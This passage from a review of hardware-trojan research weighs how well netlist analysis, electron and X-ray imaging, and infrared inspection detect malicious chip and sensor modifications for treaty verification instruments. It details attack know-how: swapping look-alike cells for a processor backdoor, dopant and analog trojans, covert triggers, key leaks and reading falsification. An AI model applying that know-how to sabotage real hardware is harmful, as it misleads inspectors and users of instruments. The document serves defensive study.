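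Software can also search the netlist for suspicious structures without running the circuit. This can help find trojans added during design, but not those added by a foundry, unless the examiner first reconstructs a netlist from the silicon. Many recent detectors use machine learning and train on TrustHub, a public collection of circuits with and without trojans, whose largest circuits have only tens of thousands of gates.

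Popryho and colleagues tested three such detectors on larger designs. Their seven designs had between 30,000 and 1.8 million nodes, with up to 9.7 million connections, and they inserted trojan-like circuits into parts that are hard to control or observe:

- HW2VEC noticed rarely active signals in the smallest design but did not correctly locate the trigger. In the next design its performance on the rarest signals was no better than chance, and it could not process the four largest designs at all.
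- Netwise could process all seven designs, but its sensitivity fell in the four largest.
- NetVGE flagged parts of the affected circuits in designs of up to 1.8 million nodes, with an accuracy between 49% and 70%. It did not find the exact trigger.

Popryho and colleagues summarise this as a failure to detect the trojans, which somewhat understates NetVGE's performance. But an accuracy of 49% to 70% is of little use in a large design, where trojans typically make up far less than 0.1% of the signals. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean signals would raise about 18,000 false alarms in the largest design.

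The researchers suggest that the detectors' architecture is part of the problem. A trigger and its payload may be many gates apart, and detectors that divide a large netlist to save memory can cut the path between them. Training on small circuits also contributes, and the study does not show how well the detectors would do if trained on large ones. The inserted payloads were harmless imitations, so real trojans might be easier or harder to recognise. The group that ran the study also developed two of the three detectors, including NetVGE, which reduces the risk that the test was unfair to those two.

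### Trojans hidden inside cells

Saravanan and colleagues assume that a library vendor or foundry has altered some standard cells before the design house uses them. Each altered cell contains a small circuit that corrupts the cell's output after a sequence of rare inputs. The synthesis software treats it as an ordinary cell. Because a netlist lists the cells in a design but not the transistors inside them, the netlist is identical to that of a clean design.

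They created these trojans in four designs of between 1,990 and 160,756 gates. Altering 20 cells increased the smallest design's area by 3.6% and its power by 3%, and the largest design's area by 0.05% and its power by 0.04%. They tried to detect the trojans with up to 100,000 random patterns, MERO and a newer test generator called LATENT, machine-learning detectors, and software that checks whether two netlists compute the same function. None of these methods detected the trojans in any design.

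Some of these failures were inevitable. A detector that reads only the netlist cannot distinguish two identical netlists, and an equivalence check will correctly find them equivalent. The random test was also very short, since 100,000 patterns would take a ten-thousandth of a second at a billion patterns a second. The failures of MERO and LATENT are more informative, because both are designed to produce rare values, though not a particular sequence inside a cell.

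Saravanan and colleagues conclude that existing techniques are "unable to detect" this class of trojan, but they tried no side-channel measurements. Chakraborty and colleagues regard those as more effective for trojans larger than about 0.1% of a circuit's area. By that standard, the trojans in the three smaller designs are large enough to be worth looking for, but those in the largest design might well escape detection. An examiner could also check each cell in the library separately, which would be much easier than testing every chip made from the library.

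### How far the failures generalise

Plenty of evidence shows that particular tests miss particular trojans, but researchers have rarely tried enough tests to show that no practical test can find a given type. For functional testing alone, the 64-wire trigger does support that broader claim, because a tester who does not know the secret value has no practical way to find it by trial, however good the equipment. The 48-bit counter, however, would go off after 33 days of continuous running. Running a chip for that long is practical for one monitor that will guard a warhead, but not for every chip on a production line.

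The claim is harder to support if it covers side-channel tests, because a trigger that is harder to fire is usually larger and easier to measure. A2 mostly avoids this trade-off, so it is plausible that no affordable electrical test would reliably find it in a large chip, although its designers did not try such tests.

No study supports the claim that a well-made trojan would evade every possible electrical test. Adding a circuit or changing a transistor's doping alters the chip's electrical behaviour to some extent, and whether an examiner can measure the change depends on the equipment, the reference used for comparison and the time available. New measurements, such as Nguyen and colleagues' use of reflections, may reveal what older ones missed. The Defense Science Board judged in 2005 that electrical testing could not reliably detect an alteration. That judgement still fits the evidence,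 since it allows for tests that sometimes succeed.

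## Whether imaging the silicon can find a trojan

Photographing a chip's circuits can reveal a trojan even while it is dormant, because the extra or altered parts are still present, so the examiner does not have to trigger it or measure its power use. The examiner needs images sharp enough to tell one standard cell from another, and a trustworthy layout file to compare them with. Electron microscopes can provide such images, but preparing the chip for them destroys it. X-rays and infrared light can spare the chip, but X-ray imaging is slow and infrared light shows much less detail.

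### Photographing a chip from the back

A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It shows only the surface, so an examiner first has to reach the transistors, for instance by stripping off the wiring layer by layer. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues instead milled and etched away the silicon underneath the transistors and photographed the cells from below. In the images, the small vertical metal connections called vias appear as bright dots. Different types of cell usually have different patterns of vias.

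The team then compared every cell with the layout file:

1. Software joined the overlapping images into one picture of the chip.
2. It read the position and type of each cell from the layout file and matched the positions to the picture, correcting for distortions.
3. Where the layout file had only filler, it searched for vias, which would indicate an added logic cell.
4. Everywhere else, it compared the cell with a reference image of the type named in the layout file.

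A "red team" made ten changes to the layout files for each of four chips, and a "blue team" tried to find them. Changing the files instead of the silicon creates the same kind of mismatch between the two without the expense of manufacturing altered chips. On each chip, four cells appeared to be additions and six replacements.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
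| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms (added cells) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms (replaced cells) | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The blue team found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. This suggests that an attacker using A2 cannot rely on its ordinary-looking gate going unnoticed. The experiment did not include an A2 trigger, but the trigger would also need metal connections where the layout file has none.

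Replacements were harder to find, and the blue team missed half of them at 28 nm. These misses matter more than the 343 false alarms, because an analyst can check each flagged cell but has no reason to check one the software passed.

The chips were also small. One microscope would need about five months to photograph a 100 mm² chip at the rate achieved on the 28 nm chip.

### Why a clean sample does not clear the batch

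Nobody can install a chip after milling away its back, so a clean result is only indirect evidence about the chips that remain. The inference is sound if the imaged chip and the remaining ones were all made with the same masks and process. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) describes how someone at a foundry could break this assumption by using a separate mask to put a trojan into a few bank cards from a larger batch.

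Suppose 10 chips in a batch of 100 contain a trojan, and the examiner destroys three chosen at random. Even if the imaging never misses a trojan, the chance that all three chips are clean is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 ≈ 0.73

The examiner would have to destroy 25 chips to bring the chance of missing the trojan below 5%. If the attacker had altered the layout file before the foundry made the masks, all 100 chips would contain the trojan and examining one would be enough. Examining a few chips therefore works well against someone who intercepts the file, but less well against a foundry that can put the trojan in only some of the chips.

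*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors that users can verify, concludes that destructive imaging needs a "cut-and-choose" procedure. This is the same idea as the random selection of instruments proposed for treaty inspections.

### Cells that look alike

The images at 28 nm were noisier than those of the older chips, and the cells themselves might look more alike. Either or both could have caused the misses, but a better microscope would fix only the noise. In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues re-analysed the public images from the 2023 study to find out how much each factor contributed.

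They compared cell types by their vias alone. For each type, their software aligned 50 images of the cell and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. A speck of dust or a flaw in one image therefore had little effect. The software then laid the patterns of two types over each other and counted two vias as a match if they were closer than half the chip's minimum feature spacing. If the cells have a and b vias, and m of them match, the similarity score is

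m / (a + b − m)

For example, two versions of an OR gate have 13 and 15 vias, of which 12 match. Counting each matching pair once gives 16 vias, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with nothing in common score 0. Dorschel and colleagues compared only cells of equal width, because others would not fit in the same space, and only cells with different functions, because swapping equivalent cells would not change what the chip does.

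Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was 0.50 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the older chips. An attacker can choose the most similar pairs, however, and three of the four libraries contained pairs with identical patterns:

| Process node | Identical pairs | What the cells do | Cells of these types on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR | 8,298 |
| 65 nm | 0 (highest score 0.97) | – | – |
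| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 | 31 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four inverter–buffer pairs, one XOR–XNOR pair | 9,631 |

An XNOR gate gives the opposite output to an XOR gate, and a buffer passes its input on unchanged, while an inverter reverses it. The two cells in each identical-looking pair are therefore logical opposites, so swapping one for the other reverses a signal. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions".

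They conclude that the problem lies mainly in the cell libraries, and they expect it to get worse in more advanced processes. The conclusion is fairly convincing because the averaging removes most of the noise that a better microscope would remove. The prediction is less certain because it depends heavily on a single 28 nm library. The three older chips show no steady trend, since the 40 nm library has fewer highly similar pairs than the 65 or 90 nm ones.

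The number of identical pairs also doesn't reliably show how exposed a chip is. The 90 nm library has only one such pair, but its cells occur almost as often on the 90 nm chip as the cells of all five pairs do on the 28 nm chip. On the 40 nm chip, an attacker would have only 31 cells to use.

The 65 nm library isn't safe either, even though it has no identical pairs. Dorschel and colleagues also tested how often their software would miss a swap when it had to judge cells individually, without averaging. At 65 nm, it missed about half of the swaps in two of the ten most similar pairs. Those images contain many bright flaws, which the software mistook for vias.

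### A backdoor made from two or three swaps

To find out what an attacker could do with such cells, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core. A small circuit in the processor checks whether a program has enough privilege for the operation it requests. They made this check always pass by swapping three XOR and XNOR gates in a 65 nm layout and two inverters and buffers in a 28 nm layout. The vias and the lowest wiring of the new cells matched those of the originals, so no wires had to move.

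They checked the designs in simulation but did not manufacture them. They could still judge what nearly all the altered cells would look like, because the 2023 images show chips made from the same cell libraries.

The backdoor is hard to find with a microscope, but because it has no trigger, a functional test aimed at the right circuit could expose it by running a program that attempts a forbidden operation. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor with a trigger would need many more swaps.

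They also describe the cells in both versions as indistinguishable. This fits the 28 nm version, but by their own measure no pair of cells in the 65 nm library is identical, so an examiner might notice those three swaps.

Even at 28 nm, "indistinguishable" applies only to these images, which were taken from the back of the chip with one type of microscope. Two cells with different functions must differ physically somewhere, and another method might reveal the difference. Removing the layers from the front could help distinguish some of the pairs, although Dorschel and colleagues expect it to help little with the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm.

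The analysis covers only swaps within the foundry's library, so a chip that passes this inspection could still contain another kind of trojan, such as a newly drawn cell or a change in doping.

### Designing a chip that is easier to inspect

In the same study, Dorschel and colleagues applied their method to the 2023 challenge and found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. However, the red team had chosen its replacements at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose from the identical pairs.

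The method raised fewer false alarms than the original method at 90 nm (30 instead of 136) and at 28 nm (91 instead of 343). It raised slightly more at 40 nm (16 instead of 11) and far more at 65 nm, where the flaws in the images produced over 5,000 instead of 6. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but in their results it did so on only two. They recommend using both methods together, because the original compares whole images and is less affected by those flaws.

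Designers can also avoid the problem by telling their software not to use any cell that has a look-alike. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced, so the swap would be visible. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28 nm design by excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its signal delays by 0.047%.

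At that price, anyone who commissions a chip for an important instrument should probably do it. Two treaty partners who designed a chip together could agree in advance which cells to exclude. But the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip cannot choose its cells and usually has no layout file to compare the chip with.

### Making doping visible

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that microscopes can reveal dopant trojans. The trojans' inventors had assumed otherwise less than a year earlier, because dopant trojans leave every transistor and wire in place. Sugawara's team examined a test chip that used doping in the same way to hide its functions from competitors. They removed the wiring down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors, and photographed the contacts with an optical microscope, an electron microscope and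 a focused ion beam.

The electron microscope worked best because its beam leaves electric charge on the contacts. How easily the charge drains depends on the doping underneath, so some contacts look brighter than others. Engineers already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to find faults in chips. A transistor's source and drain can be n-type or p-type, and so can the well around them. Sugawara and colleagues could tell all four combinations apart. In the altered inverter described earlier, n-type regions replace p-type ones in an n-type well, so the contacts above them should have the wrong brightness.

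Imaging the contacts is slow because they require higher magnification, which can mean 16 times as many images as for a metal layer. If a metal layer took two days to photograph, the contacts could take a month. The image quality must also be even across the whole chip, or a poor patch could look like a change in doping. Sugawara and colleagues showed that doping is visible, but they did not search a full-sized chip for a dopant trojan that someone else had hidden.

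An examiner could reduce the cost by photographing only the most important circuits. In the radiation monitor, these might include the comparison with the limit and the alarm output. This approach depends on guessing correctly where an attacker would place the trojan. A large processor could also have many important circuits, which would limit the saving.

### X-rays and the need for a synchrotron

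X-rays pass through both silicon and metal, so they can map a chip's interior with its layers intact. The sharpest method is X-ray ptychography, in which a narrow beam illuminates the sample at many overlapping spots and a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each one. Software, rather than a lens, forms the image by working out which structure would have produced all the patterns. Combining views from many angles gives a three-dimensional map.

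In *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (2017), Mirko Holler and colleagues mapped parts of chips with a resolution of 14.6 nm. They did not know the design of one of the chips. By 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland that included Holler had improved the resolution to 4 nm, enough to show individual transistors in a commercial chip made in a 7 nm process. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), they replaced each long exposure with a series of short ones, which let them detect and correct a slight wobble in the beam.

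The 4 nm scan took 40 hours and covered only a tiny piece of a chip. The X-rays came from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron, which is a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Physics Today reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron could, in theory, shorten the scan to an hour. In September 2025, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who worked on the scan, wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods were still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They plan to speed up the scans by making use of the regular, flat layers in which chips are built.

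The method is also not entirely non-destructive. For some scans, researchers first cut a small cylinder out of the chip, which ruins it, as milling does. Aidukas and colleagues present the imaging of whole, undamaged chips as one of the main advantages of X-rays, but they are also looking for ways to lower the dose because the radiation can damage the sample.

Opinions differ on how serious an obstacle the need for a synchrotron is. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* points out that every region with a large chip industry has one, and that the cost is comparable to that of some kinds of electron microscopy. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, objects that someone could replace the chip on its way back from the synchrotron. An inspector could carry the chip by hand, but would still have to trust the people who run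 the synchrotron and the software that produces the map.

A smaller machine would help with both problems. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describe one built from a modified electron microscope. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample, and the platinum gives off X-rays that pass through the circuit to a detector. The team scanned part of a chip made in a 130 nm process at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, enough to show its 160 nm wires.

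The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, compared with around 240 hours using the group's previous detector. Fonseca and colleagues think that less than two hours would have given similar quality. They had to thin the chip to six layers of circuitry and a few micrometres of silicon before scanning it, so this method also destroyed the chip. Scanning one square millimetre of those six layers would take about three years at ten hours per scan, or between seven and eight months at two hours. The 2023 team photographed areas of about that size in one or two days, but their images showed only the cells, not the wiring above them.

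### Infrared inspection by the owner

Hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang wants owners to be able to check the chip inside their own device. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect a little light in that range. Huang removes the infrared filter from a digital camera, shines infrared light on the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers. The chip can stay on its circuit board, but its back has to be exposed, as it is in several common types of package.

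The wavelength of the light limits the detail. In Huang's sharpest picture, each pixel covers about 1.1 micrometres, while a logic cell in a 28 nm process may be only 0.8 micrometres tall. The pictures show memory blocks, converters and areas of dense logic, but not individual gates. Huang writes that doping changes would be invisible to infrared light, X-ray ptychography and electron microscopes. Sugawara and colleagues had already disproved this for electron microscopes, but they did not try the other two.

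Huang suggests combining the images with self-tests. A trojan that interferes with a self-test has to supply the correct answers, which takes extra circuitry. If the test also depends on the chip's earlier state, the trojan needs even more circuitry. He roughly estimates that in a 28 nm process, a few bits of that earlier state would make the trojan cover several square micrometres and change how that part of the chip reflects infrared light.

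He did not test this on a trojan, and it would not apply to all of them, because a dormant A2 has no answers to fake. The A2's trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, which would cover about ten pixels in Huang's sharpest picture. An owner might notice a change that small by comparing it with a clean picture, but could easily overlook it without one.

Other optical methods may eventually show more. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) proposes identifying gates by photographing the back of a chip at several wavelengths. The method takes advantage of the limited set of standard cells designers use to build chips, but the paper demonstrates it only theoretically.

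Huang has since helped produce the Baochip-1x, a chip intended for this kind of inspection, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes in a 22 nm process. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, a May 2026 post on his blog, bunnie studios, considers whether someone could hide extra memory in the chip. An attacker could store malicious software in a few kilobytes of secret memory and keep that memory switched off until a particular sequence of commands arrived. Software that searched the chip for memory would then be very unlikely to find it.

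The smallest memory block shows up even in a picture from a simple home setup, so the owner can count the blocks and compare the number with the published source code. Adding columns to an existing block would also be visible, because each group of columns needs its own supporting circuits. Huang thinks a single extra row would probably show at 22 nm, but he cannot rule out that someone at the foundry could make one too small to notice. He estimates that inspection limits the memory an attacker can hide to a few dozen bytes at most, down from several kilobytes. The clearest pictures in the post came from an expensive laser microscope, and a home setup would show less detail.

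Huang sells the chip, so he has a commercial interest in the method, but he is open about its limits. The comparison also requires a published design. The owner of a closed chip could count its memory blocks but would not know how many there should be.

Unlike the other methods, infrared imaging lets an inspector examine the chip that will make the measurement, inside the finished instrument and shortly before use. This would make it harder for a host to replace an approved chip with a newer, more capable one, such as a forged 6502. Infrared imaging could not show that every gate was correct, so the inspector would still want to dismantle some of the other units and examine them under an electron microscope.

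Even the Baochip-1x is only partly open to inspection. According to bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, the source code is public for every part that computes with data, but not for the voltage regulators, the clock generator or the circuits that connect the chip to the outside world. Huang compares these parts to wires, since data should leave them unchanged, but admits that he cannot rule out a backdoor in them. In a measuring instrument, closed parts like these could affect the signal before it reaches the open processor.

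## Whether a sound chip guarantees a true reading

A sound processor does not guarantee a true reading, because an attacker who cannot safely alter the processor can still tamper with the rest of the instrument. This applies whether the evidence that the processor is sound is a verifiable ASIC's proof or the well-documented design of the 6502 in IBX II.

### Where a false value can enter the signal chain

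A change as slight as longer wires can make a sensor easier to manipulate. Wang and colleagues directed radio waves at a temperature sensor with 1 cm wires and could lower its reading by 2.2 °C or raise it by 5.6 °C. With 10 cm wires, which respond to different frequencies, they could lower it by 11.6 °C or raise it by 27.1 °C. The longer wires added no parts to the sensor, and an examiner who noticed them would probably see nothing wrong.

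An amplifier can turn a harmless vibration into a false reading. An inclination sensor contains a tiny moving part that vibrates when exposed to sound at the right pitch. The vibration swings the output equally up and down, so it averages out. If the output spends half its time at 2 volts and half at 1 volt, the average is 1.5 volts. An attacker who adds a resistor to the amplifier's power supply might lower its maximum output to 1.8 volts. The average then falls to 1.4 volts, and the later stages convert the drop into a false tilt reading. Wang and colleagues added one component per sensor, then used a 720 Hz tone to shift one sensor's reading by up to 159° and a 518 Hz tone to shift another's by 26°. Unaltered sensors gave correct readings during the same tones.

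A converter measures voltage at regular intervals, and a filter in front of it removes signals that change too fast for the converter to follow. If the converter takes 1,000 measurements a second and a 1,000 Hz signal gets past the filter, each measurement falls at the same point in the wave's cycle, so the converter reports a steady extra voltage that does not exist. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker could let such signals through by changing a resistor or capacitor in the filter, though the trojans they tested altered other parts of the measurement chain.

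Finally, the processor needs stored calibration constants to turn the converter's number into a physical quantity. Achamyeleh, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security*, studied a solar inverter with a temperature sensor that produces 0.6 volts at 0 °C and another 0.01 volts for each degree above that. A processor that reads this sensor has to calculate

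T = (V − 0.6) / 0.01

If someone changes the stored 0.6 to 0.65, the device reports every temperature 5 degrees too low, so a true 25 °C (0.85 volts) appears as 20 °C. The sensor, converter and processor all still work correctly. Comparing the silicon with the layout file would not reveal the change if the constant is in rewritable memory.

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that such attacks work. They tested 14 sensors and tried to trigger each trojan 50 times, with success rates between 82% and 100%. Until triggered, the altered sensors behaved much like unaltered ones, though the team used a lenient standard, treating deviations below 5% as hard to notice because common commercial sensors can be wrong by that much. One altered platinum thermometer differed from an unaltered one by 2.2% on average, or about 1 °C at 50 °C, which a careful calibration should reveal. The trojans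 in the two inclination sensors changed power use by about 16%. The team points out that power use also varies a lot in normal operation, but an examiner could hold the sensor still and compare it with an unaltered one.

The team built the trojans on circuit boards around ready-made sensors. The most compact one measured about 6 by 2 mm, roughly a thousand times as long and as wide as A2's trigger. The experiments therefore show that the circuits work, but not that a foundry could hide them inside a sensor chip.

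### Trojans in analog and radio circuits

Other researchers have put trojans on the chip itself. Chips that combine digital and analog blocks usually contain a test bus, wiring that lets factory equipment put each block into special test modes. *Digital-to-Analog Hardware Trojan Attacks* (Elshamy, Di Natale and colleagues, 2021) describes a trojan with its trigger hidden in a crowded digital block. When the trigger fires, the trojan sends a pattern of bits over the test bus to an analog block, which enters a test mode or changes its settings. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a voltage regulator in simulation and on a radio receiver with hardware measurements.

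The paper claims that nobody can detect or prevent the attack "in the analog domain". This is true for an examiner who looks only at the analog block's circuit, which the attack leaves unchanged. But testing the block's output while the trojan is active should reveal the poorer performance. The attack is designed to degrade the analog block or stop it working. In an instrument, a slight change in an amplifier's gain would be more useful to a cheat, and it is unclear how precisely this method could control such a change.

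Analog trojans can also leak secrets, which is the host's worry in a treaty inspection. *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain* (Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris, 2017) describes a chip that encrypts data and transmits it by radio. The trojan reads the 128-bit key from its register and sends one key bit along with each encrypted bit. One version adds a single transistor to the power amplifier, which makes the transmission slightly stronger when the key bit is 0. Another adds transistors to the circuits that generate the radio pulses and slightly raises the frequency instead.

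The chip's designers measured the transmission power of 40 clean chips and 40 with each of the two versions of the trojan. Even at the strongest of 15 settings, every altered chip stayed within three standard deviations of the clean average, so all of them would have passed a test of transmission power. An attacker with an antenna and an oscilloscope could still recover the key. But an examiner can use the same regularity that makes the key readable to detect the trojan. When all the chips transmitted the same six blocks of data, a statistical analysis of the combined measurements clearly separated the three groups. Antonopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis would not have worked on a trojan that stayed dormant during the test.

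The group later tried to make the leak useless without finding the trojan. *Trusted and Secure Design of Analog/RF ICs* (Subramani, Volanis and colleagues, 2019) describes randomly varying the chip's operating point so that an eavesdropper no longer knows which small differences carry the key. In experiments on a wireless encryption chip, this greatly increased the eavesdropper's errors.

A trojan can leak data without a transmitter. Ranganatham, Adiga and colleagues (2026), in *Analog Pin Directionality as an Exfiltration Attack Surface in Mixed-Signal ICs*, put a trojan in the amplifier of a pulse sensor, which measures blood flow by shining light into the skin. They had the chip made in a 55 nm process. The trojan connects a small extra transistor to the amplifier's input stage, shifting the voltage there by 3.7 millivolts. Switching the transistor on and off sends bits out through a pin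 that designers treat as an input. The team recovered a 256-bit message without errors at 6 bits per second. They also report rates of up to 10,000 bits per second, but these come from a simple alternating pattern.

The trojan reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of the pulse reading by only 0.03 decibels, from 16.3. In simulations, it disturbed the voltage at the pin by at most 5.9% of the pulse signal, compared with 34.3% for ordinary differences in manufacture and temperature. Standard tests check whether an amplifier meets its specification, so they don't check for a message on an input pin. Ranganatham and colleagues say a test designed to look for one could find it. They assumed, but did not build, the parts of the trojan that would obtain a secret and determine when it acts.

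The pulse reading hardly changed because the trojan switched 500 times a second and a filter removed everything above 100 Hz. A filter of this kind would let the same shift through if it stayed on. In a circuit that read the inverter's temperature sensor, a steady 3.7 millivolts would be an error of about 0.4 °C. The team did not test this, but the calculation suggests that a trojan built to leak information could easily be changed to falsify readings.

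There is less evidence for an all-analog trojan from the same laboratory. *An Ultra-Low-Power, Area-Efficient All-Analog Trojan with Temporal Power Supply Triggering* (Ramos-Brito, 2025) describes a trojan that detects noise on the power supply, accumulates charge and then corrupts the signal in a circuit that identifies people by their heartbeat. A foundry made the chip in a 55 nm process, but tests of the finished silicon were still planned when the thesis appeared in April 2025, so the evidence that the trojan works comes from simulation.

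### Small errors that no crash reveals

A measuring instrument that reads slightly low still works normally, whereas taking over a computer means changing how it behaves, which may make other software fail noticeably. If the radiation monitor sounds its alarm above 1,000 counts and the true count is 1,040, a trojan that lowers every reading by 5% gives 988, and the alarm stays silent. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 32, so a user who saw 988 would have no reason to doubt it.

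The user also rarely knows the correct value, since otherwise they would not need to measure it. Inspectors can test the instrument on something whose value they already know, but these tests often follow a routine that the instrument could detect.

Los Angeles County inspectors test a fuel pump by running five or ten gallons into a calibrated steel container, and they allow an error of about 0.5%. From 1995, drivers complained that Mepco's stations in southern California had cheated them, yet the pumps passed inspection. Undercover investigators then pumped random amounts and found that the pumps delivered 7% to 25% less than they displayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Make Sure Drivers Get Their Fair Share at the Pumps*. Prosecutors accused four men of reprogramming the chips in 140 pumps at 12 stations.

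The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* (1998) adds that the pumps were accurate at one, five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors routinely tested. Drivers lost about $1 each, or about $1 million in total. A prosecutor said station staff might not have known. Mepco and its president paid $640,000 in a civil settlement without admitting liability. In 1999 a station owner and his brother pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to Zev Yaroslavsky's *A measure of good news?*, an article on the website of a former county supervisor.

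The culprits altered the pumps after manufacture, so this was not a foundry trojan. But the case confirms that people have rigged instruments to cheat everyone except the inspector, and that an instrument with an error at least 14 times the legal tolerance can pass official tests. Drivers exposed the fraud because they had a rough measure, the size of their fuel tanks. An inspector at a nuclear site has no comparable measure and no customers who might complain.

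### Secret tests and secret cues

Blind testing is the obvious response. The inspector mixes tests with real measurements so that the instrument cannot tell them apart. If it falsifies a fraction f of all readings at random, and the inspector can recognise each false result, the chance of catching it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If an instrument falsifies 5% of its readings, the chance of catching at least one false reading in 60 tests is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If it falsifies only 1%, the same confidence requires 299 tests. Both numbers of tests are manageable, and the inspector does not need to know how the trojan works.

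The calculation fails if the instrument recognises some of the tests, for example because the inspector always uses the same source. If it recognises a fraction r of them and behaves honestly each time, f in the formula becomes f(1 − r). With f = 5% and 60 tests, the results are:

| Tests the instrument recognises | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| 90% | 26% |
| All | 0% |

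A cheating host can evade the inspector's tests even if the instrument can't tell a test from a real inspection. The trojan stays dormant until it receives a cue, and the host sends the cue only while the instrument measures a real warhead. The inspector could then run 6,000 tests instead of 60 and still find nothing.

The trojans described above can be triggered in several ways. Wang and colleagues added a small microphone to an infrared motion sensor and triggered the sensor with ultrasound from a metre away. Ramos-Brito's trigger responds to the power supply, which the host may control. Achamyeleh and colleagues designed a trigger that responds to how fast the temperature reading changes. They argue that factories test equipment at different temperatures but not at particular rates of change, and that an attacker could cause the change with radio interference from up to 16 metres away.

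Blocking the signal that triggers a trojan may be easier than finding the trojan. Wang and colleagues suggest blocking radio waves with metal casings, lasers with opaque materials and sound with foam. Shielding is awkward for a microphone, which has to let sound in, but a radiation monitor can sit inside a closed metal box because gamma rays pass through thin metal. A battery would remove the host's influence over the power supply. The host could then trigger the trojan only through the gamma rays themselves, for instance by hiding a small radioactive source in the container of each real warhead.

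The inspector can also try to trigger a trojan during tests. Wang and colleagues expect that varying the strength, frequency and type of signal would expose some trojans, but they consider it impractical to find a trigger that needs a long signal or a particular pattern.

In principle, a better solution is to keep the host from knowing which measurements are tests. The inspector could place test sources in containers identical to the host's and draw lots for the order. The host would then have to send the cue during some tests too, or give up falsifying some real measurements, and the calculation for 60 tests would apply again. But the host keeps close track of its warheads and may be unwilling to let anyone bring an unidentified container near them.

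### Checking the instrument as a whole

If the inspector cannot hide the tests, the remaining options are to make the tests harder to cheat or to add something that the same trojan cannot control. The inspector can test everything from the sensor to the display, including the stored constants, with a radioactive reference source that the inspector owns and keeps. The fuel pumps are a reason to vary the source's strength and avoid customary values. If the inspector knows that strength only to within 2%, repeating the measurement cannot establish a bias of 1%. Vavrek and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing measurements from before and after the host has had the instrument, but their method finds only changes made in between.

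The inspector could also bring the source close while the instrument is measuring the real object, when any cue would be active. Chemists use a similar technique called standard addition. Suppose the object alone should give 1,000,000 counts and the source should add 100,000. A trojan that lowers every reading by 10% would make the source appear to add only 90,000. Chance typically changes this difference by about 1,400, so a shortfall of 10,000 would be obvious. If the trojan held the display at a fixed value, the source would appear to add nothing. But a trojan that always subtracted the same number would go undetected. The technique also requires an instrument that displays numbers, and an information barrier is designed not to display them.

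Cheating is harder if the second instrument works on a different physical principle. Plutonium emits both gamma rays and neutrons, so an inspector could check a gamma detector's results against those of a neutron counter. A cheating host would have to falsify both by matching amounts. However, Wang and colleagues designed their trojans for the amplifiers and filters that many kinds of sensor share. Two instruments with different sensors but the same amplifier chip could therefore contain the same trojan and respond to the same cue. The comparison is also less precise than one between identical instruments. If the inspector can predict the neutron count from the gamma rays only to within 10%, a bias of 5% in either will go unnoticed. The host would also have to accept a second device that collects secret data.

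Achamyeleh and colleagues argue that extra sensors do not stop their trojan. They are right about its payload, because the trojan uses the temperature reading only as a trigger and then disrupts the signals that control the inverter's power switches. In their experiments, this destroyed a driver chip. A trojan that falsifies a reading is easier to detect, because the false value has to agree with a second instrument's reading.

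Buying the sensor and the processor from separate makers offers limited protection, because a trojan in either one can falsify the reading. Majority voting among three chips that compute the same result protects against one bad chip, but a signal chain has no such redundancy. If the sensor and the processor each have an independent 1% chance of containing a trojan, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%, compared with 1% if both came from a single maker with a 1% chance of being dishonest.

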